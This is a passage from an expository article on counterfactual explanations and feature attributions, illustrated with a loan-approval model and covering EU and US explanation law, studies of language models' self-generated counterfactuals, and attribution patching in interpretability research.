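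Requiring data support doesn't solve this. Higher earners may owe more because a higher income leads people to buy larger homes, or because people tend to earn more and borrow more as they get older. A raise would increase the applicant's debt only in the first case, so the lender needs to know which explanation is right, but the data on existing customers could look the same in both cases.

Wachter and colleagues leave causal models out because they consider accurate ones very hard to build and to explain to the public, and they doubt that people need them. Their best argument is that the record may contain mistakes. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, correcting it would not change her debt, so it is right to vary each feature separately, and a causal model would give the wrong answer. The applicant therefore needs a counterfactual that changes her income alone if she suspects an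 error, and one that includes the effects of a higher income on other features if she is planning to earn more.

### Who chooses the distance

Recourse also requires a measure of how burdensome each change would be, which differs from person to person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues for measures that adapt to the user, based partly on a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. But Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its advice properly only if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade the applicant's privacy to respect her choices.

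A lender that has to choose on the applicant's behalf can choose in its own interest. Barocas and colleagues give the example of interest rates. Real lenders set a rate as well as approving or rejecting the loan, so somebody has to decide which rate the counterfactual should aim for, and the lender could pick the one that earns it the most. The applicant may not realise that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan.

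Offering several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, gives the loan applicant back some of the choice, but it also reveals more of the model. Anyone who knows that the loan model's boundary is straight can use two points on that boundary to work out the whole approval rule. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist methods that expose their models in this way.

Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so an income of 60 may no longer be enough by the time the applicant earns it. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has changed.

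### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introduction.

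The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same. For the loan model, those intervals would have shown that all incomes up to 50 count the same, which the applicant needs to know to interpret her gradient correctly.

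The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find an explanation clear enough if it told the person how far changes in their data would have altered the outcome.

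This passage allows counterfactuals but doesn't require them, let alone the nearest one. It leaves open how to measure distance, whether to vary features together, and whether the variation must be realistic. The "result" in the judgment can be a credit profile, so a statement about how the score responds to small changes might also qualify. An attribution against distant reference data fits the wording less well, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the woman's own data had been different. Such an attribution may still help identify the data used, even where it is uninformative about the rest of the model.

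The Court concentrated on one of the three aims, holding that the right's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A single counterfactual that mentions only income may not be enough for that, because the applicant could not tell from it that the lender also used her debt. A better explanation would be: "We used your income and your debt. With your present debt, you would have needed an income of 60. With your present income, paying off your debt would not have been enough."

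Under the judgment, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The judgment also bars national laws that deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives a further right to people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right at issue in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. "Main elements" suggests a short list of important factors more than an example of a changed application that would have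 succeeded, but the article doesn't prescribe a method.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

Under US credit law, as Barocas and colleagues described it in 2019, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons, in practice no more than four. These must be the actual reasons for the refusal and include the principal ones. The official sample form has entries such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

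The official interpretation of the rules, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to find the reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval.

When a score is a sum of separate terms, comparing an applicant with all applicants gives exactly her SHAP values with all applicants as the reference data. If the lender's applicants resemble the customers in the earlier example, her income gets −2 and her debt +1, so income is the only reason to report. Comparing her with people who only just got loans can give a different list. If their average income is 58 and their average debt is 6, she is 1.6 points short on income and 0.4 on debt, so debt becomes a second reason for the rejection.

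Barocas and colleagues say that neither method uses the decision boundary as the point of comparison. That is true of the method that compares the applicant with all applicants, but the other method uses people who only just got loans, who are on the boundary or slightly past it. This second method differs from a counterfactual search mainly in that it averages over these people instead of finding the one closest to the applicant. Both methods are only suggestions, and Barocas and colleagues are not sure that lenders use them.

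One stated purpose of the notices is to educate. When Congress passed the law, its supporters expected rejected applicants to learn where and how their credit was deficient. Barocas and colleagues see why some scholars think counterfactuals would serve this purpose, but they regard principal reasons as closer to a justification, because these tell the applicant what counted most against her even if she can't change it. Her notice could correctly state that her income was insufficient without mentioning 60.

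## The same dispute about language models

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads a written application and answers "approve" or "reject". The model still has a decision boundary, but it is harder to say which texts are near each other. The applicant can now also ask the model why it rejected her.

### Distance between texts

An application might read "She earns 45 thousand and owes 10 thousand". Edit distance, a common measure of how much two texts differ, counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Changing 45 to 60 replaces two characters, but changing it to 65 or 95 replaces only one. By this measure, incomes of 65 and 95 thousand are equally close to the applicant's, and both are closer than 60 thousand, even if the language model follows the old approval rule.

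Another measure compares the texts' embeddings, which a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use both measures in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* because they think no single distance captures how similar two texts are.

Text is also hard to change by small amounts. An income can rise slightly, but changing one letter of a word usually produces a misspelling or a different word. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review changes only a few characters but reverses the verdict. A gradient requires a quantity that can change gradually, so it exists for the numbers that the network computes from the words, but not for the words themselves.

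### Asking the model for a counterfactual

It is easy to measure the distance between two texts, but showing that a counterfactual is the nearest one requires ruling out every closer text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by putting small tables into words. They used three tasks:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations)
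- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
- whether a person has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations)

They asked each language model about every combination, so they knew its whole decision boundary. Then, for each combination, they asked the model to change the input so that its answer would switch to the other one. They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

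A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other answer when given the changed input in a fresh conversation. Mayne and colleagues measured overshooting with Gower's distance, which is the average change across features, with each change expressed as a share of that feature's range. A counterfactual's excess distance is its distance from the original minus that of the nearest input that gets the other answer. Excess distance runs from 0, for the nearest possible counterfactual, to 1.

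When the models weren't asked for a small change, their counterfactuals were nearly always valid but changed the input much more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid on all three tasks. When the price had to rise above $1.5 million, 46% of o3's counterfactuals were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

Mayne and colleagues also asked the models for the smallest change that would be enough to change their prediction, and told them how it would be measured. The changes the models gave were then mostly too small. On the income task, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%, and o3's share fell to about 40%. The table shows o3's results under both requests. The excess distances are averages over valid counterfactuals only, and the exact matches are the share of all cases in which o3 found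 a nearest counterfactual.

| Task | Excess distance, any change | Exact matches, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exact matches, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4% | 0.02 | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 18% |

A tiny change is valid only if the original was already close to the boundary, and such a change cannot overshoot by much. The small excess distances in the fourth column are therefore not evidence that o3 could locate its boundary.

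### Overshooting and undershooting

Suppose the lender's customers have incomes from 10 to 90 and debts from 0 to 40, and the language model follows the old rule. The applicant asks it for a counterfactual, and it gives one with an income of 90 and no debt. The Gower distance between this counterfactual and the applicant is (45/80 + 10/40)/2, or about 0.41. The nearest approval, an income of 60 with her debt unchanged, is about 0.09 away, so the excess is about 0.31.

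The answer is true, but she could have guessed it, since hardly any lender turns down its highest earner with no debt. It leaves out that she could have kept her debt, earned 30 less and still been approved. If the model is flexible, the answer also reveals almost nothing about other applications, as Günther and colleagues proved for counterfactuals that need not be the nearest.

An overshooting counterfactual is still a useful starting point for a search. If the applicant can query the model, she can first put her debt back to 10 and confirm that the model still approves. Then she can test the income halfway between 45 and 90, and keep halving the gap between the highest rejected and the lowest approved income. After four such tests, she knows that the minimum income she needs with her present debt is between about 59.1 and 61.9.

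A counterfactual whose change is too small to alter the prediction is worse because it is false. If the model tells an applicant that an income of 50 would have been enough, she may get a raise to that amount, reapply and be rejected with the same score.

### Why the models miss the boundary

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a counterfactual might be invalid only because the model's decision boundary moved. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this instead of relying on single runs. Mayne and colleagues checked for it in Llama 3.3 on the income task by rewording the question in 50 ways and increasing the randomness of the answers. The predictions changed only in a narrow strip around the boundary, and 91% of the invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every wording.

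Difficulty with the distance measure doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the strongest models. Given a house and four others, o3 picked the closest of the four in all 1,000 trials. The models that don't write out their reasoning before answering were right only 58% to 72% of the time, so this difficulty may be part of the problem for them. The same overshooting and undershooting appeared with three other distance measures, including Wachter and colleagues' scaled Manhattan distance, and with 20 wordings of each request. However, Mayne and colleagues ran these checks only with Llama 3.3 on house prices.

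A more likely explanation is that the models do not work out how they would answer the changed input. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before giving its counterfactuals. The distances were correct, but the texts often referred to the classifier as a different system, and none tried to predict the model's own answer to the changed input. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation.

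All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The closest follow-up appears to be Kalyvas and colleagues' study, but its ten models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are no newer. Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, and then to make the smallest edit to each text that would change their own answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues' smallest had about 1 billion.

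Kalyvas and colleagues also found that the edited texts stayed close to the originals, but this is weak evidence that the edits were no larger than necessary. For example, changing one eight-letter word in a 1,000-character review might be enough to change the prediction. If the model changed three such words, the edit would be three times as large as needed, but closeness would fall only from 0.992 to 0.976 on their scale, where 1 means identical. They do not claim that the counterfactuals are the nearest possible.

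The prompt also affected the results. In one condition, the model first had to name the evidence behind its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. An explanation that seems more sensible to people can therefore be a worse guide to the model.

### Predicting the model's other answers

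Most explanations that language models give of their own answers are ordinary reasons rather than counterfactuals. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging such a reason by its counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether it lets people predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is good in this sense if the model does give that answer, even though it is false.

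In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was factually sound but misleading about the model, because a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, and it said that it isn't.

Their procedure measures precision and generality. Language models write questions related to an explanation, and people mark which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's real answers. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation scores higher if it covers more varied questions.

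We can apply both measures to the loan model. "The lender rejects everyone with an income of 50 or less" is perfectly precise, but it implies nothing about an applicant with an income of 70. "We rejected you because your income was below 50" might lead people to expect the lender to approve an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 10, but the lender would reject that applicant.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision was between 77% and 84% on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. It was between 85% and 93% on choosing which of two replies people would prefer, although in that task GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.02. Training models to give explanations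 that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation. Later work measures this baseline. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, have people and language models predict answers first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar procedure to compare reasons in a model's own words with feature attributions put into words.

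*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also compares predictions with and without the explanation, and concludes that self-explanations do help. It tests on inputs near the original, and compares this to how LIME fits a simple model in a local region. Chen and colleagues instead reward explanations that apply to a wide variety of inputs. An explanation that holds only nearby could do well on the first test and badly on the second, so choosing the test inputs raises the same dispute over how far from the instance an explanation should apply.

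### Replacing a value inside the network

Researchers who study a language model's internal workings face the same choice. They want to know which parts of the network produced an answer. The usual test, activation patching, compares the original prompt with a contrasting one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, with a contrasting prompt about Beijing. The test has three steps:

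1. Run the model on both prompts and record the value that one part of the network computes on each.
2. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt again, but replace that part's value with the one from the Beijing prompt.
3. Measure how much the output changes, for example in the probability of "Spain".

The contrasting prompt has the same role as the baseline in an attribution. If part of the network only detects that the prompt contains a city, it has the same value for Barcelona and Beijing. Replacing its value for one city with its value for the other changes nothing, even though the model's answer may depend on that part. A contrasting prompt about a fruit could reveal its effect.

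Activation patching needs a separate run for every part. By Kramár and colleagues' count, a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, gives 2.7 billion neuron values in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient at the original prompt. For each part, it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two values:

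estimated effect = (contrasting value − original value) × gradient at the original value.

This method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It is local because it assumes that the slope at the original value stays the same all the way to the contrasting value.

### When the gradient gives the wrong effect

The loan model computes an internal value, a − 50, before replacing negative numbers with 0. This value is −5 for the applicant and 30 for the customer with an income of 80. Patching 30 into the applicant's calculation raises her score by 6, from −2 to 4. But the gradient at −5 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 35 × 0 = 0 and misses the most important difference between the two people.

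The estimate also depends on which customer we start from. Patching −5 into the other customer's calculation lowers that customer's score by 6, but the gradient there is 0.2, so the estimated change is −35 × 0.2 = −7. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a similar overshoot in a real network, where the effect levelled off on the way to the contrasting value. Overall, their estimates were about twice the measured effects and matched them poorly (R² = 0.27).

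Attention heads, which control how much information a language model takes from each earlier token, have flat regions. If one token already gets almost all of a head's attention, small changes hardly affect that attention, but a large change can move it to another token. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the new attention exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the loan model, the same method would mean computing max(0, 30) = 30 exactly and multiplying the rise from 0 to 30 by the remaining slope of 0.2, which gives the correct +6.

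They also found that estimates can fail when effects cancel. Suppose a part of the model raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, one twentieth of the true effect. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

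Kramár and colleagues first use the estimates to screen the model's parts, then measure the highest-ranked ones by activation patching. This corrects overestimates, but a part whose effect the gradient misses may not rank high enough to be measured. In their tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching still found the important parts with less computation than the alternatives. They tested how well it ranks the parts, but not how accurately it estimates the size of each effect.

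In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution patching's errors for 14 combinations of model and task. On the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the new value, not to the curve of the patched part.

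Their correction adds a term for how the gradient changes in the direction of the contrasting value. They can also divide the path into several steps and recompute the gradient at each. The table gives the errors for some of their tests, in which models had to recall a fact or complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps |
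|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The one-step correction still uses only information from the original value, and for Pythia it more than doubled the error. It would not help with the applicant either, because the gradient doesn't change around −5. Five steps from −5 to 30 would give an estimate of 5.6, close to the true 6, because four of the five gradients come from outside the flat region. *SAGE* (2024) describes a similar remedy for zero gradients, which applies Integrated Gradients between the two values. But more steps made little difference on factual recall, where the errors were largest.

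A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that for a single prompt, the errors of many parts have the same sign. They measured a small representative sample by activation patching and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their computing time to measure the parts with the largest estimates. For Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the parts with the largest estimates. When they took the median error from those parts instead of a representative sample, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

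They also used exact measurements on some prompts to correct each part's average effect on new prompts. For recalling facts, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models, but for the names task it raised the error by 52% in one of them.
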